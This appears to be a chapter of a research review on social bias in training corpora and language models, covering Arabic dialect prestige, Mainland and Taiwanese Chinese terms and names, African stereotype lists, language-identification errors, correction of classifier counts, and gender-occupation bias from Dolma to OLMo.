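Arabic speakers learn Modern Standard Arabic (MSA) at school and use it for news, official documents and most formal writing. At home they speak a dialect, which differs by country, region and class. Nobody grows up with MSA as a first language, whereas many Americans grow up speaking something close to standard English. An article in MSA therefore gives few clues about where its author comes from. Dialect appears mainly in informal writing, so a corpus made mostly of news will contain little of it.

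Arabic dialects also differ in prestige. In Egypt, the speech of educated people in Cairo has the most, and in language software "Egyptian Arabic" usually means this variety. Sa'idi, the dialect of Upper Egypt in the south, is the country's second most spoken, but many Egyptians stereotype its speakers as rural and uneducated.

Eida, Dolan and colleagues (*Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, 2026) tested whether models show this preference too. They took sentences from a corpus of Sa'idi and made a Cairene version of each, usually by changing a single feature, such as the prefix that marks the future tense. A third version replaced the feature with a meaningless form of similar length. They compared the probabilities five models gave to the three versions of 134 sentences.

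Four of the models rated the Cairene version most probable about 80% of the time, even though the rest of the sentence was usually still Sa'idi. The fifth, Llama 3.1 8B, rated the Cairene version highest 50% of the time, the Sa'idi version about 39% and the meaningless version 11%. With 134 sentences, the gap between Cairene and Sa'idi for that model could be due to chance. When the Cairene version ranked first, the Sa'idi version ranked above the meaningless one about 90% of the time, so the models do seem to recognise Sa'idi as Arabic.

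A preliminary test by Eida and colleagues on other sentences complicates this result. It used a collection with the same sentences in MSA and in the dialects of three Egyptian cities. Four of the five models preferred MSA, as expected; the exception was NileChat, which had extra pretraining on Egyptian text. But Aswan, in Upper Egypt, came second, ahead of Alexandria and Cairo. Sentences from different cities can differ in wording as well as dialect, so the edited sentences are the fairer comparison. Still, the reversal suggests that the models' preference may depend on which features a sentence contains.

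The team also rewrote multiple-choice exam questions to see whether dialect affects the answers. The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, when they replaced two or more Cairene features with Sa'idi ones. The figures in brackets are for meaningless replacements.

| Model | Questions written in MSA | First Egyptian set | Second Egyptian set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-2 8B | −3.3 (−8.6) | −3.9 (−8.6) | −1.5 (−4.9) |
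| Llama 3.1 8B | −2.0 (−3.9) | −0.8 (−0.8) | −1.4 (−0.7) |
| NileChat 4B | −1.9 (−5.6) | −3.6 (−5.6) | −2.7 (−6.8) |

Every model did worse with Sa'idi features, but the drops were small. Jais-2, built for Arabic and English, showed the most consistent drops, which were statistically significant on nearly every set. For Llama, the effect was significant in only two cases and disappeared when the questions contained more Sa'idi features.

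Eida and colleagues also report a much larger figure: of the questions NileChat answered correctly with a Cairene feature, it got up to 35% wrong with the Sa'idi one. But of the questions it answered correctly with the Sa'idi feature, it also got about 28% to 32% wrong with the Cairene one. Most of the 35% is therefore due to the model changing its answers easily, so the overall change in accuracy is a better measure of the harm to Sa'idi speakers.

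Eida and colleagues attribute the preference to a shortage of Sa'idi text online, which some of them had documented in earlier work, but they didn't measure how much Sa'idi any model's training data contained. They also suggest that the shortage may sustain itself, because people who expect software or other users to handle their dialect badly may avoid writing in it.

### Insults, Egyptian Arabic and a guess about the Gulf

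Elsafoury and Hartmann (2025), in *Out of Sight Out of Mind*, measured how readily 23 models associate insults with 270 marginalised groups, many of which earlier studies had ignored. The groups were from Egypt, the other 21 Arab countries, Germany, Britain and the United States. To test models that fill gaps in text, they wrote pairs of sentences about each group, one insulting and one not, and counted how often the model favoured the insulting one. A score of 50% means no preference.

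| Model | Egyptian Arabic | MSA |
|---|---|---|
| AraBART | 70.0% | 50.0% |
| AraBERT | 65.4% | 61.9% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 59.5% | 56.0% |
| AraAlBERT | 56.0% | 42.4% |

All four scored higher in Egyptian Arabic. The difference may come from wording rather than prejudice against the groups named, because the two sets of sentences use different words, and a translated insult may sound more natural in one variety than in the other. For religion and ethnicity, the Arabic models also scored high for dominant groups, so these scores are weak evidence that the models single out minorities.

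Some of the lowest scores were for groups that Arabic news rarely covers, such as Ahmadi Muslims. Elsafoury and Hartmann suggest that the models may have learned no associations with these groups. If so, these low scores reflect a lack of knowledge, as they did for some models tested in Konkani.

To test chatbots and other models that write text, the team counted completions that contained words from a list of hurtful terms. The scores were much lower in Arabic than in English. BLOOM, for instance, scored 11.2% in MSA and 27% in English. But the Arabic list has only 1,147 entries, compared with 3,360 for English, and some of the Arabic entries are English words. The Arabic scores may therefore be low only because the list missed most Arabic insults.

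Elsafoury and Hartmann suggest that the Egyptian scores are higher because the models learned from too little Egyptian text. Some models were trained on news, which is in Modern Standard Arabic (MSA). Others were trained on web pages and Wikipedia, which the researchers believe are mostly in dialect, and mostly Gulf dialects because internet access is better in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, Bahrain and Kuwait.

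The researchers didn't count dialects in any corpus, and parts of their argument are doubtful. The main Arabic Wikipedia is in MSA. Egypt also has more than twice as many people as those four Gulf countries combined, so it could produce more text even if a smaller share of Egyptians were online. They tested one model trained on dialect text, and it scored 57.6% in Egyptian Arabic and 34.1% in MSA, so training on dialect text doesn't necessarily remove the gap. To learn whether Gulf dialects dominate, they would have needed to identify the dialects in the training text, or at least test the model on Gulf sentences.

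### Script and vocabulary as clues to region

People in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia mostly write Chinese in Simplified characters, while those in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau use Traditional ones. The script is therefore a proxy for region that software can easily detect. The proxy is also easy to remove, because converting a text to the other script mostly means replacing each character with its counterpart.

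Vocabulary is a more reliable sign of a Chinese page's origin than script. A computer mouse is "shubiao" on the mainland and "huashu" in Taiwan, and converting "shubiao" to Traditional characters doesn't turn it into "huashu". A page in Traditional characters that uses "shubiao" may well be a converted mainland page. Counting pages by script alone could therefore overstate how much of a corpus comes from Taiwan, much as raw counts can overstate how often Arab names appear.

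*Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, on 110 terms that differ between mainland China and Taiwan. The researchers gave each model a definition in simplified or traditional characters, asked for the word, and repeated every question 15 times. They counted an answer as correct if it used the mainland term for a simplified prompt or the Taiwanese term for a traditional one.

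Ten of the 11 models were correct more often in Simplified Chinese than in Traditional Chinese. The exception, Breeze, was designed for Traditional Chinese and did about equally well in both. All 11 were more likely to answer with the other region's word when the question was in Traditional characters. On average, models gave mainland words at least three times out of 15 for 37.5 of the 110 terms in Traditional Chinese, but made the opposite mistake for only 4.4 terms in Simplified Chinese. These answers name the right object, so the models often interpreted the question correctly but used the wrong regional word.

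The researchers then searched nine public corpora for the terms. The table shows the average number of records that contained each term in six of those corpora.

| Corpus | Main script | Mainland terms | Taiwanese terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu Baike, a mainland encyclopedia | Simplified | 71.1 | 1.4 |
| Chinese C4 | Simplified | 5.9 | 1.2 |
| Taiwanese Wikipedia | Traditional | 17.7 | 27.1 |
| Common Crawl pages | Traditional | 0.6 | 3.2 |
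| C4 pages | Traditional | 7.2 | 314.2 |
| C4 | Both | 29.2 | 16.8 |

Each region's words are more common in its own script, but mainland terms still appear about two thirds as often as Taiwanese ones in the Taiwanese Wikipedia, while Taiwanese terms are almost absent from Baidu Baike. When models got a term wrong in Traditional Chinese, its Taiwanese form tended to be relatively rare, even in Traditional corpora. This fits the idea that models use mainland words because those words appear more often in their training data.

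The searches probably covered only part of each corpus. The mixed C4 corpus has about 10 billion records, and the list includes words like "subway" and "bicycle", which should appear far more than 29 times. The averages are also sensitive to a few very common terms, which probably account for most of the 314.2. Like mC4, these corpora are only stand-ins for the models' training data.

### Choosing an employee by name

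Lyu and colleagues found that models favoured Taiwanese names over mainland ones, so a shortage of Taiwanese text does not seem to make models favour the mainland in general. They took 152 mainland names and 200 Taiwanese names from lists of the most popular names in each place. In each prompt, they listed ten of each in random order, told the model that all 20 people had similar abilities, and asked it to choose the one whose name suggested the best qualifications. Each model got 18,000 prompts per language, in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese.

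Most models chose Taiwanese names more than half the time, whatever the language of the prompt. ChatGLM-2, from mainland China, always favoured mainland names, as did Taiwan-LLM when the prompt was in English or Simplified Chinese.

The names' popularity didn't explain the preference. Matching the names by how common they were in each region made little difference, and most models showed no significant link between how often they chose a name and how often it appears in Common Crawl.

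Gender explained some of the preference for Taiwanese names. The mainland list had 18 men's names and 134 women's, while the Taiwanese list had 100 of each, so a typical prompt included about one mainland man and five Taiwanese men. Every model except Baichuan-2 chose men's names more often. With equal numbers of men and women from each region, the preference weakened, but most models still had it.

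The individual characters in a name also seem to affect whether models choose it. Models tended to choose names whose surnames they were more likely to generate in general, and most of them gave higher probabilities to the Taiwanese surnames. Two models gave reasons for their choices without being asked, and used words like "talented" more often for Taiwanese names. The character "jun", which can mean talented, makes up almost 5% of the characters in the Taiwanese given names but appears in none of the mainland ones.

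Age may explain some of these differences, but Lyu and colleagues didn't test it. The mainland list includes names like Jianguo ("build the country") and Guihua ("osmanthus flower"), which suggest people born in the decades after 1949. Many of the Taiwanese names sound like those of younger people. A model asked to choose an employee might avoid a name that suggests someone near retirement, wherever that person comes from.

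To isolate the effect of script, Lyu and colleagues used three women's names that appeared on both lists in visibly different characters. Most models now preferred the Simplified version. The researchers conclude that script partly explains the preference for Taiwanese names, but this result suggests otherwise. If models favour Simplified characters when the name is the same, they must choose Taiwanese names for some other reason, despite the script.

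Their tokenization explanation has the same problem. For most models, names take more tokens in Traditional characters, so if splitting a name puts it at a disadvantage, Taiwanese names should have done worse. The script test used only three names, all of them women's, so it can't settle the question, but it does show that models can treat two spellings of one name differently.

### Differences between regions that share a script

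Script is too coarse a proxy for many purposes, as Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *RegioZH*. They tested 11 models on 2,607 multiple-choice questions about local expressions, such as "kick ball", which in Singapore and Malaysia can be an order for Milo, a chocolate malt drink. Average accuracy was 60.9% for expressions from Taiwan, 58.1% for mainland China, 54.2% for Malaysia, 39.4% for Hong Kong and 31.5% for Singapore.

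Regions that share a script differed by as much as 27 points, the gap between the mainland and Singapore. Each region had its own questions, so some sets could have been harder than others, but people scored between 78% and 86% on all five. Converting the Hong Kong questions to Simplified characters lowered accuracy substantially, while converting the Taiwanese ones made little difference. Hong Kong's questions often use Cantonese words and grammar, which Traditional characters may help a model recognise.

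Models also rank regions within mainland China. Di, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Regional Bias in LLMs From Abstract Stereotype to Concrete Social Decision-Making*, asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, to rate the residents of China's 34 provincial-level regions. The models' competence ratings were largely similar. Across the 31 mainland regions, these ratings rose with the size of the local economy (average correlation 0.81), while warmth ratings fell slightly (−0.33).

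The researchers also had the models choose between two people who differed only in their region, for example for a job or a university place. In 20 of the 54 combinations of model and task, one region won every comparison and another lost every one. A forced choice can make a region win every time on a very slight preference, so these results show how consistent the rankings are but not how strong the preferences are.

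Competence ratings were also higher for provinces with more broadband users (0.61), which Di and colleagues treat as a sign of how visible a region may be online. But provinces with large economies also tend to have more broadband users, and neither this study nor Zheng and colleagues' study examined training text. Counting how often a large Chinese corpus mentions each province, and recording the words used to describe it, would help show whether the models' rankings reflect their training text.

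## How can proxies be measured in a language with few resources?

Researchers studying dialects, names and identity terms in Somali or Konkani text have to build most of the tools first, with help from people who know the society. The main danger is mistaking the tools' errors for facts about the corpus. If a classifier wrongly flags only 0.4% of other text but the dialect is rare, most of the text it flags can still be false positives. Software also often misidentifies the language of a page. Lists that link names to caste or religion need care too, because they can help people discriminate.

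### Decide what to count

*SoUnD Framework* (Díaz, Dev and colleagues, 2023) offers a general plan for examining how a dataset represents people. To find out who is in the data, a researcher counts identity terms, pronouns, dialects and personal information such as email addresses. Topics, offensive language and the origin of the text show what else the data contains. The researcher then combines the two kinds of information, for example by listing the topics that appear most often with each identity term.

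For each analysis, Díaz and colleagues record whether it uses the text itself or a classifier's prediction, which tools it needs, how much effort it takes and what a developer could do about the result. They rate counting identity terms as low effort if a list of terms exists. They rate analyzing dialect as high effort and note that no comprehensive dialect classifier exists. These ratings reflect tools made for English and Western data, and Díaz and colleagues expect the analyses to take more work elsewhere.

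In the C4 corpus, for example, terms for old age appeared 110,000 times, often with words such as "dementia" or on pages about assisted living and anti-ageing products. Deleting such pages would take little effort but would leave even fewer mentions of older people. A developer could instead collect more text, or test the finished model for the same bias.

Díaz and colleagues call this representation low as well as skewed, but they give no comparison, such as the number of mentions of younger adults. They also do not report how accurate their classifiers were. Their framework is a good checklist of what to measure, but it has no method for correcting counts for classifier errors.

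### Choose the social axes with people who live there

The usual mistake in choosing which groups to measure is to import a list from another country. In Goa, such a list would probably miss the distinction between people who write Konkani in Devanagari and those who write it in Roman letters, or between locals, migrants and people who have returned from the Gulf. Barbosa and colleagues included all these groups because Barbosa is Goan and checked the choice with other Goans.

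The three Goans who checked the stereotypes for that study came from different regions and religious communities, and they agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.446). Researchers should consult people from several groups rather than relying on one insider, and record who disagreed, since a stereotype may be familiar in one community and unknown in another.

Two recent projects did this on a larger scale in Africa. For *SAFARI*, Verma, Ammah and colleagues (2026) interviewed people by phone, with quotas for each country's main ethnic groups. Interviewers spoke each participant's preferred language and asked for 10 to 15 common stereotypes, at most three about any one group. For *AfriStereo*, Le Beux, Audu and colleagues (2025) ran an online survey and recruited volunteers through social media and personal networks.

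| | SAFARI | AfriStereo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 410 | 107 |
| Countries | Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa | Kenya, Nigeria, Senegal |
| Payment | Above the local minimum wage | None |
| Languages of the list | English and 15 others | English, partly translated from French |
| Stereotypes | 3,534 (3,206 of them also in another language) | 1,163 |
| Stereotypes about ethnic groups | 1,919 (54%) | 184 (16%) |

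The way the researchers asked their questions probably explains much of the last row. The AfriStereo survey had set categories for gender, age, profession, ethnicity and religion, so each got a fair number of answers. SAFARI let participants choose which groups to talk about, a better way to learn what divisions matter. After ethnicity and gender, the most common axis was region in Nigeria and profession in Ghana, while race and nationality ranked high in South Africa.

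Both samples have gaps. About 68% of AfriStereo's volunteers were from Nigeria, and only about a dozen were from Senegal. Most volunteers were 35 or younger and lived in well-connected cities. SAFARI had at least 100 participants per country from 56 ethnic groups, but missed people without a phone or a reliable connection. Its Swahili list shares only four identity terms with an earlier Swahili collection and adds 168, so both lists are probably incomplete.

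### What a list of stereotypes can reveal about a corpus

Neither team counted its stereotypes in training text. They tested models instead, and both tests are hard to interpret.

Verma and colleagues gave six models pairs of sentences, one about a group and one about a trait, and checked whether each model treated one as following from the other. Gemini 3 Pro did so most often, in 36.2% of cases for Kenyan stereotypes in English and 38.8% in Swahili. For South African stereotypes, its rates were 16.0% in English and 18.6% in Zulu. Across the results, the rate was higher in the African language than in English in 17 of 24 comparisons, although the researchers write that rates were higher in English "in many cases". A higher rate may not mean more prejudice, because a model that understands little Akan might also connect a group with traits that nobody associates with it. Testing such traits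 would have shown whether it does.

Le Beux and colleagues tested 11 open models from 2019 to 2024. Nine significantly preferred the stereotype to its opposite, in 63% to 78% of pairs. But the sentences in each pair name the same group with opposite traits, as in "Women are caring" and "Women are uncaring". "Caring" is a much more common word than "uncaring", so a model might prefer the first sentence whichever group it was about. Keeping the trait and changing the group would have avoided this problem.

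For a corpus study, the lists are most useful as pairs of words to search for. If a word for greed appears with "Kikuyu" more often than expected by chance, and more often than it does with the names of other Kenyan groups, the corpus may repeat a stereotype that Kenyans recognise. A low count is harder to interpret, because people may voice the stereotype only in speech, writers may word it differently, or the corpus may hardly mention the group.

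Wording is a particular problem for SAFARI because many interviewers spoke a language fluently but couldn't write it well. Except in Swahili, they took notes in English, and professional linguists translated the notes back into the original language, so a Twi or Hausa entry may differ from what the participant said. Interviewers also noticed that stereotypes often sounded less offensive in English. Before searching a corpus, a researcher should ask native speakers how people would normally phrase each stereotype.

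Le Beux and colleagues used AI tools to generate another 3,917 stereotypes, which they keep separate. A corpus study should leave these out, because a match might only show that the AI had learned from similar text.

### Collect every form of an identity term

Swahili usually marks the plural at the start of a word, so the Mijikenda people of the Kenyan coast become "Wamijikenda". A search for the whole word "Mijikenda" misses this form. Adjectives change too, from "mvivu" for one lazy person to "wavivu" for several. Searching for any word that contains the name can return words that don't refer to the people, since "Zulu" is also part of isiZulu, the language, and KwaZulu-Natal, a province.

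Native speakers can write out the forms, and a researcher can then read about 50 random matches for each one to see whether it refers to people. Stereotype lists are a poor source of forms because their makers merge variants. Verma and colleagues merged "Igbo" with "Igbos", and Le Beux and colleagues merged "the elderly" with "old people". Merging makes survey answers easier to count, but a search has to include the original variants.

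Searching for Konkani text in only Roman or only Devanagari script would also leave out everyone who writes in the other. Missionaries established Roman letters as the main script for Konkani under Portuguese rule, and Konkani in Devanagari gained official status in Goa only in 1987.

A search may miss even correctly spelled words if software has garbled them. Dahir (*SomaliWeb v1*, 2026) examined the Somali part of HPLT v2, a large multilingual web corpus that its developers had already cleaned. After Dahir removed exact duplicates and short pages, 56% of the remaining documents still contained damaged characters that software could repair. This kind of damage often affects apostrophes, which Somali uses as a letter, so researchers should repair the text before searching it.

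### Build name lists without exposing people

Where no public table of names exists, researchers can ask volunteers for their name and group, or use records such as electoral rolls if the law allows it. A common mistake is to give each name a single label. If 12 of 15 sampled people with a surname belong to a group, the estimated probability of membership is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 93%. A good list therefore includes the number of people used to estimate each probability and the region they came from. Díaz and colleagues point out that Hispanic surnames are common in both Latin America and the Philippines, so a list made in one place can be inaccurate in another.

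A more accurate name list is also more useful to someone who wants to discriminate. Bertrand and Mullainathan's résumé experiment showed that American employers treat applicants differently because of their names. An employer who can't tell a Dalit surname from a Brahmin one could use a list to do the same, and a government could use one to sort millions of people by caste or religion, even if they had never stated either. During the Second World War, Dutch population registers that recorded religion helped the German occupiers find Jews. A name list could serve a similar purpose where no such register exists. It would also harm people outside the group who share a name with its members.

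Volunteers can agree to share their own surname, but not on behalf of everyone else who has it. Verma and colleagues let participants skip any question or withdraw, and kept nothing that could identify them. These measures protect the people interviewed, but a name list also puts others with the same surnames at risk.

The safest option is to avoid names when identity terms can answer the question. If a study needs names, the researcher can keep the list of them on a restricted system, run the counts there and publish only group totals. Others then can't easily check the probabilities, so a few outside researchers should be able to inspect the list under an agreement. Members of the groups concerned should also have a say in whether anyone makes the list.

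The corpus may also expose people's personal details. Dahir found strings that look like email addresses in about 7.9% of the finished Somali documents, and Presidio, a tool for removing personal data, doesn't cover Somali. A researcher should mask such details before giving pages to readers.

### Find dialect markers in text from known speakers

An outsider may mistake a caricature of a dialect for the dialect itself, or choose words that reflect a group's favourite topics instead of its way of speaking. To avoid these mistakes, researchers can collect writing on the same topics from people who state their group and region, look for features that are much more common in one group, and test those features on new writers. *Benchmarking Sociolinguistic Diversity in Swahili NLP* (2025) pairs Swahili text with details of the speakers' tribe, gender and education. Models made more errors on text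 with loanwords, tribal vocabulary or Sheng, a mixed urban variety that began in Nairobi.

Editing a corpus can remove evidence of dialect. For *Building low-resource African language corpora* (2025), researchers paid speakers of three Kenyan languages, Kidaw'ida, Kalenjin and Dholuo, to contribute text. Skilled speakers then corrected the spelling and grammar. Those corrections suit a general corpus, but a dialect study should keep the uncorrected version because some of the "errors" may be dialect features.

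### Check the language labels before counting

Developers use software to sort web pages by language, and they usually test it on clean text. For *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) had native speakers label 373,230 lines of web text in 109 language varieties. GlotLID, which covers more languages than the other seven programs they tested, had an average F1 score of 96.5 on professionally translated sentences but 68.6 on the web lines. The two tests include different languages, which may explain part of the gap. On the other hand, the researchers used existing programs to find text for the speakers to label, so pages that all the programs missed were not in the test.

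Dahir tested three language-identification programs on 40 lines of Somali. A widely used one from fastText recognised only three lines. The other two scored too closely to rank on such a small sample. One of them, GlotLID, missed 11 lines, which it assigned to unrelated or distant languages such as Kinyarwanda and Fulfulde. *AfroScope* (2026) lists ambiguous language codes among the known faults of multilingual corpora.

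Sometimes a language is missing from a corpus by design. For one of its sources, *SEA-LION* (2025), a project to build language models for Southeast Asia, used a fastText classifier to keep web pages in ten languages. The list includes Indonesian but not Javanese, which tens of millions of Indonesians speak, so that source will contain Javanese pages mainly where the classifier mislabeled them.

A count of zero needs careful interpretation. GlotLID labelled none of 1,077,804 Somali documents as Maay Maay, a variety spoken mainly in southern Somalia. Dahir suggests that this is because Maay Maay is mostly spoken, because earlier filters removed it, or because GlotLID failed to recognise it. Running GlotLID on a few hundred texts known to be in Maay Maay would test the last explanation.

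*An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025) reports a check of HPLT v2 in which speakers of 22 languages read 50 random documents from each of four groups of web crawls. For most languages, no more than about 3% of the documents were in the wrong language, but the figure was 11% for Scottish Gaelic and 31% for Asturian. The check covered only pages that the software accepted. To find out what the software missed, speakers would also need to read pages that it rejected or assigned to similar languages.

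### Sample by source

In many small languages, a corpus represents a few institutions more than it does the speakers. In 1,320 of the 1,868 combinations of language and script in *FineWeb2* (2025), more than half the documents come from websites related to the Bible or Wikipedia. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) describes Jehovah's Witness publications as the second-largest source of text in African languages, after the Bible. A count of Christian names in such a corpus might mostly measure how many copies of the Gospels it contains.

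State media can dominate a corpus in the same way. *Echoes Across Vietnam's Highlands, Delta, and Coast* (2026) presents a corpus of 44,367 documents in three minority languages of Vietnam. All 27,808 Khmer documents come from the national broadcaster VOV and four regional outlets. These documents can show how official media write about Khmer people, but not how Khmer speakers write to one another.

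When a dialect is rare in a corpus, researchers can sort documents by source, sample each source separately and weight the results by each source's share of the corpus. Suppose forums make up 4% of a corpus, 5% of forum pages contain the dialect, and no other pages do. The dialect then appears in 0.04 × 0.05 = 0.2% of all pages, so a random sample of 500 would include about one dialect page. A sample of 250 forum pages and 250 others would include about 12, which is enough to start studying them.

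Duplicates should be removed before proxies are counted. In the Somali part of HPLT v2, 17.3% of documents were exact copies of others. Quality filters should be applied only after the count. Dahir's filter removed the 15% of documents whose letter sequences were least like those in Somali Wikipedia, and Dahir warns that it gives lower scores to news with many Somali names. Counting names after this step would therefore give too low a total.

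### Correct the count for classifier errors

Suppose a dialect classifier flags 0.5% of a corpus. Tests on hand-labelled text show that it recognises 80% of dialect documents (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99.6% of the others (its specificity). The flagged documents include both real dialect and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

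Solving for the true share gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

= (0.005 + 0.996 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.996 − 1) = 0.001 / 0.796 ≈ 0.13%

In a million documents, the classifier flags 5,000. About 1,256 of the million are in the dialect, and the classifier finds 1,005 of them. The other 3,995 flagged documents are false alarms, so only about one in five flags is correct.

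The next table keeps everything the same except the specificity.

| Specificity | Estimated true share | Flagged documents that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 0.50% | 80% |
| 99.7% | 0.25% | 40% |
| 99.6% | 0.13% | 20% |
| 99.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 99.4% | −0.13% | Impossible |

At a specificity of 99.5%, false alarms would account for every flagged document. At 99.4%, the classifier should have flagged 0.6% of the corpus, more than it did, even if the corpus contained no dialect, so the estimate is meaningless. Deas and colleagues found real corpora in which the classifier labelled as few as 0.007% of documents as African American English, and there the correction would give a positive result only if the specificity were above 99.993%.

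Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use the same correction for language models that grade answers, and give a formula for its uncertainty. For a very large corpus, leaving out some small adjustments, it is:

standard error = √[ (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀) / m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁) / m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Here θ is the true share, q₁ is the sensitivity measured on m₁ dialect documents, and q₀ is the specificity measured on m₀ other documents. Even with 10,000 documents for measuring specificity, the estimate in the example is 0.13% plus or minus 0.16 percentage points, a range that includes zero. Narrowing the margin to 0.05 points would take about 96,000 documents. The sensitivity hardly affects the margin, because θ² is tiny when a dialect is rare.

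Few projects can label that much text, but reading a random sample of the flagged documents is far cheaper. If native speakers find that 80 out of 400 are correct, the true share is:

flagged share × share correct / sensitivity = 0.005 × 0.20 / 0.80 ≈ 0.13%

The margin is now only about 0.03 points, if the sensitivity is accurate. To measure sensitivity, a researcher has to find dialect documents without using the classifier, for example by asking speakers which websites use the dialect. Those documents may be easier to recognise than typical ones.

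Error rates from one corpus may also be wrong for another. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works on a different mix of documents if the classifier's errors depend only on whether a document belongs to the category. This condition probably doesn't hold for dialect. For instance, the classifier for African American English wrongly labeled lists of rappers' names as the dialect, and some websites have many more such lists than others.

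Suppose two corpora both contain 0.13% dialect, but the classifier's specificity is 99.6% in one and 99.8% in the other. It will flag 0.5% of the first and 0.3% of the second. Using 99.6% for both would give the second corpus an estimate of −0.13%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which assuming the same AI grader error rates for two models made the better one look clearly worse. The paper recommends checking that sensitivity + specificity − 1 is large and similar in both settings. In the first corpus it is 0.796, which looks reassuring despite the error above, so for rare dialects a researcher should also compare the false-alarm rate with the flagged share.

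### Have native speakers read, and report the uncertainty

At least two people should read each page, with flagged and unflagged pages in random order and the classifier's label hidden. In CommonLID, only 12.9% of lines had more than one annotator. Annotators gave conflicting labels to 3.2% of these lines, and more than half of the conflicts were between kinds of Arabic. People who agree on the language of a text may therefore still disagree about its dialect.

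Small samples give imprecise estimates. A native speaker judged all 20 documents Dahir sampled to be well-formed Somali, but that result would still be plausible if up to about 14% of the corpus were faulty. Speakers who check documents also deserve something for their work. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues made anyone who annotated at least 100 documents a co-author, which suits researchers, but other speakers may prefer to be paid.

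*Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), in which an AI agent audits Slovak web text, sets a useful standard for reporting problems. The agent must write a query that retrieves the documents affected by a problem and measure how much of the corpus they make up, so that other researchers can repeat the count. This standard doesn't work for missing text, because no query can retrieve pages that a filter has already removed.

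The final margin of error should include uncertainty from both the sample and the classifier. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) does this for a study of 82 scientific papers. In each of 10,000 rounds, the researchers drew 82 papers at random, allowing repeats, varied the classifier's error rates within the range chance could produce, and applied the correction. The middle 95% of the corrected estimates formed the confidence interval. In a corpus study, the researcher would draw whole websites, because pages from one site often share an author or a template and so aren't independent. If many of the corrected estimates are negative, the researcher should report an upper limit. In the example, measuring specificity on 10,000 documents gives an upper limit of about 0.3% of the corpus, and the dialect may be absent.

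## Do disparities in a corpus pass into the model trained on it?

The clearest evidence that disparities pass from corpus to model concerns gender and jobs. A model trained on the Dolma corpus associated jobs with men and women much as the corpus did. Other models developed most of their measured preference for stereotypes early in pretraining. Experiments that vary the training data are harder to interpret, because many of the changes affected scores no more than a different random start would. Models also handle African American English (AAE) worse than the standard variety in several ways, but nobody has traced this to the amount of AAE in a particular corpus.

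### What would count as evidence

A language model learns its associations about social groups from text, but it is hard to show that a particular disparity in a particular corpus caused them.

The simplest evidence is a correlation between disparities in the corpus and in the model. If a corpus mentions women more often with some jobs than with others, a model trained on it should do the same. But most English corpora probably associate nursing with women and plumbing with men, so a match with one corpus doesn't prove that the model learned the pattern from it.

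Researchers can also test checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. If a stereotype appears before fine-tuning, fine-tuning can't have created it. These tests can show at which stage of training a stereotype arose, but not which text caused it.

The strongest test is to change the training data and keep everything else the same. Two models trained on identical text will still differ if they start from different random values or are given the text in a different order. Researchers therefore need to train several models on each corpus to know whether the difference between models trained on different corpora is larger than chance would produce.

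Similar behaviour in many models is weaker evidence. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) had 23 models write roughly 650,000 stories in ten languages. A quarter of the associations that human raters judged harmful appeared in at least half of the models. The researchers suggest that the models inherited these associations from similar pretraining data and tuning methods. This is plausible, but they didn't compare the stories with any training text, and their explanation doesn't separate the effects of the data from those of tuning.

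### Women and men at work in Dolma and OLMo

Thaler, Köksal and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Can Bias Go?*, compared a corpus with the model trained on it. They chose OLMo 7B because its developers had published its training corpus, Dolma. For each of 220 occupations, they sampled up to 100,000 documents and counted gendered words like "she" and "him" in sentences that mentioned the job. Only 28 of the occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. "Homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%.

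They then gave the model openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber" and sorted the responses by gender. They also tested OLMo 7B SFT, a version fine-tuned on example answers, and OLMo 7B Instruct, a version further trained to prefer better answers to worse ones. The three models generated over 3 million responses.

| | Average distance from an even gender split (percentage points) | Average change in women's share from Dolma (percentage points) |
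|---|---|---|
| Dolma | 25 | |
| OLMo 7B | 35 | −8.5 |
| OLMo 7B SFT | 21 | +10.5 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | 25 | +27.1 |

The untuned model's gender split across occupations correlated strongly with Dolma's, whatever the prompt or generation settings. Women were rarer in Dolma than in the US workforce, and rarer still in the model's responses. The model therefore resembled the corpus more than the labour market, although another web corpus might have matched the model's responses just as well.

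Thaler and colleagues conclude that the model amplified the corpus's bias, but the 8.5-point drop may partly come from how they counted. They counted individual words in Dolma, but labelled each model response as a whole and discarded responses with words for both genders. Suppose every response mentions two people, each with a 30% chance of being a woman. Then 9% of responses mention only women and 49% only men. Discarding the mixed responses lowers women's share from 30% to 16% (9/58), even though the model amplified nothing. Most responses probably describe one person, so the real distortion should be smaller. The Dolma counts also contain errors, because "model" can mean a type of car and "driver" a piece of software.

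### Why tuning moved the models towards women

Fine-tuning changed the gender balance more than pretraining had. In computing and mathematics, women's share rose from about 18% in Dolma to roughly 65% in the responses of OLMo 7B Instruct. The Instruct model's average distance from an even split is the same as Dolma's only because its responses now skew towards women in most jobs.

Some of the change may come from the prompts, because the untuned model completed sentences while the tuned ones answered requests such as "Describe a specific person who is a plumber." A fair comparison would give all three models the same prompts, but Thaler and colleagues found that the untuned model needed incomplete sentences to respond coherently.

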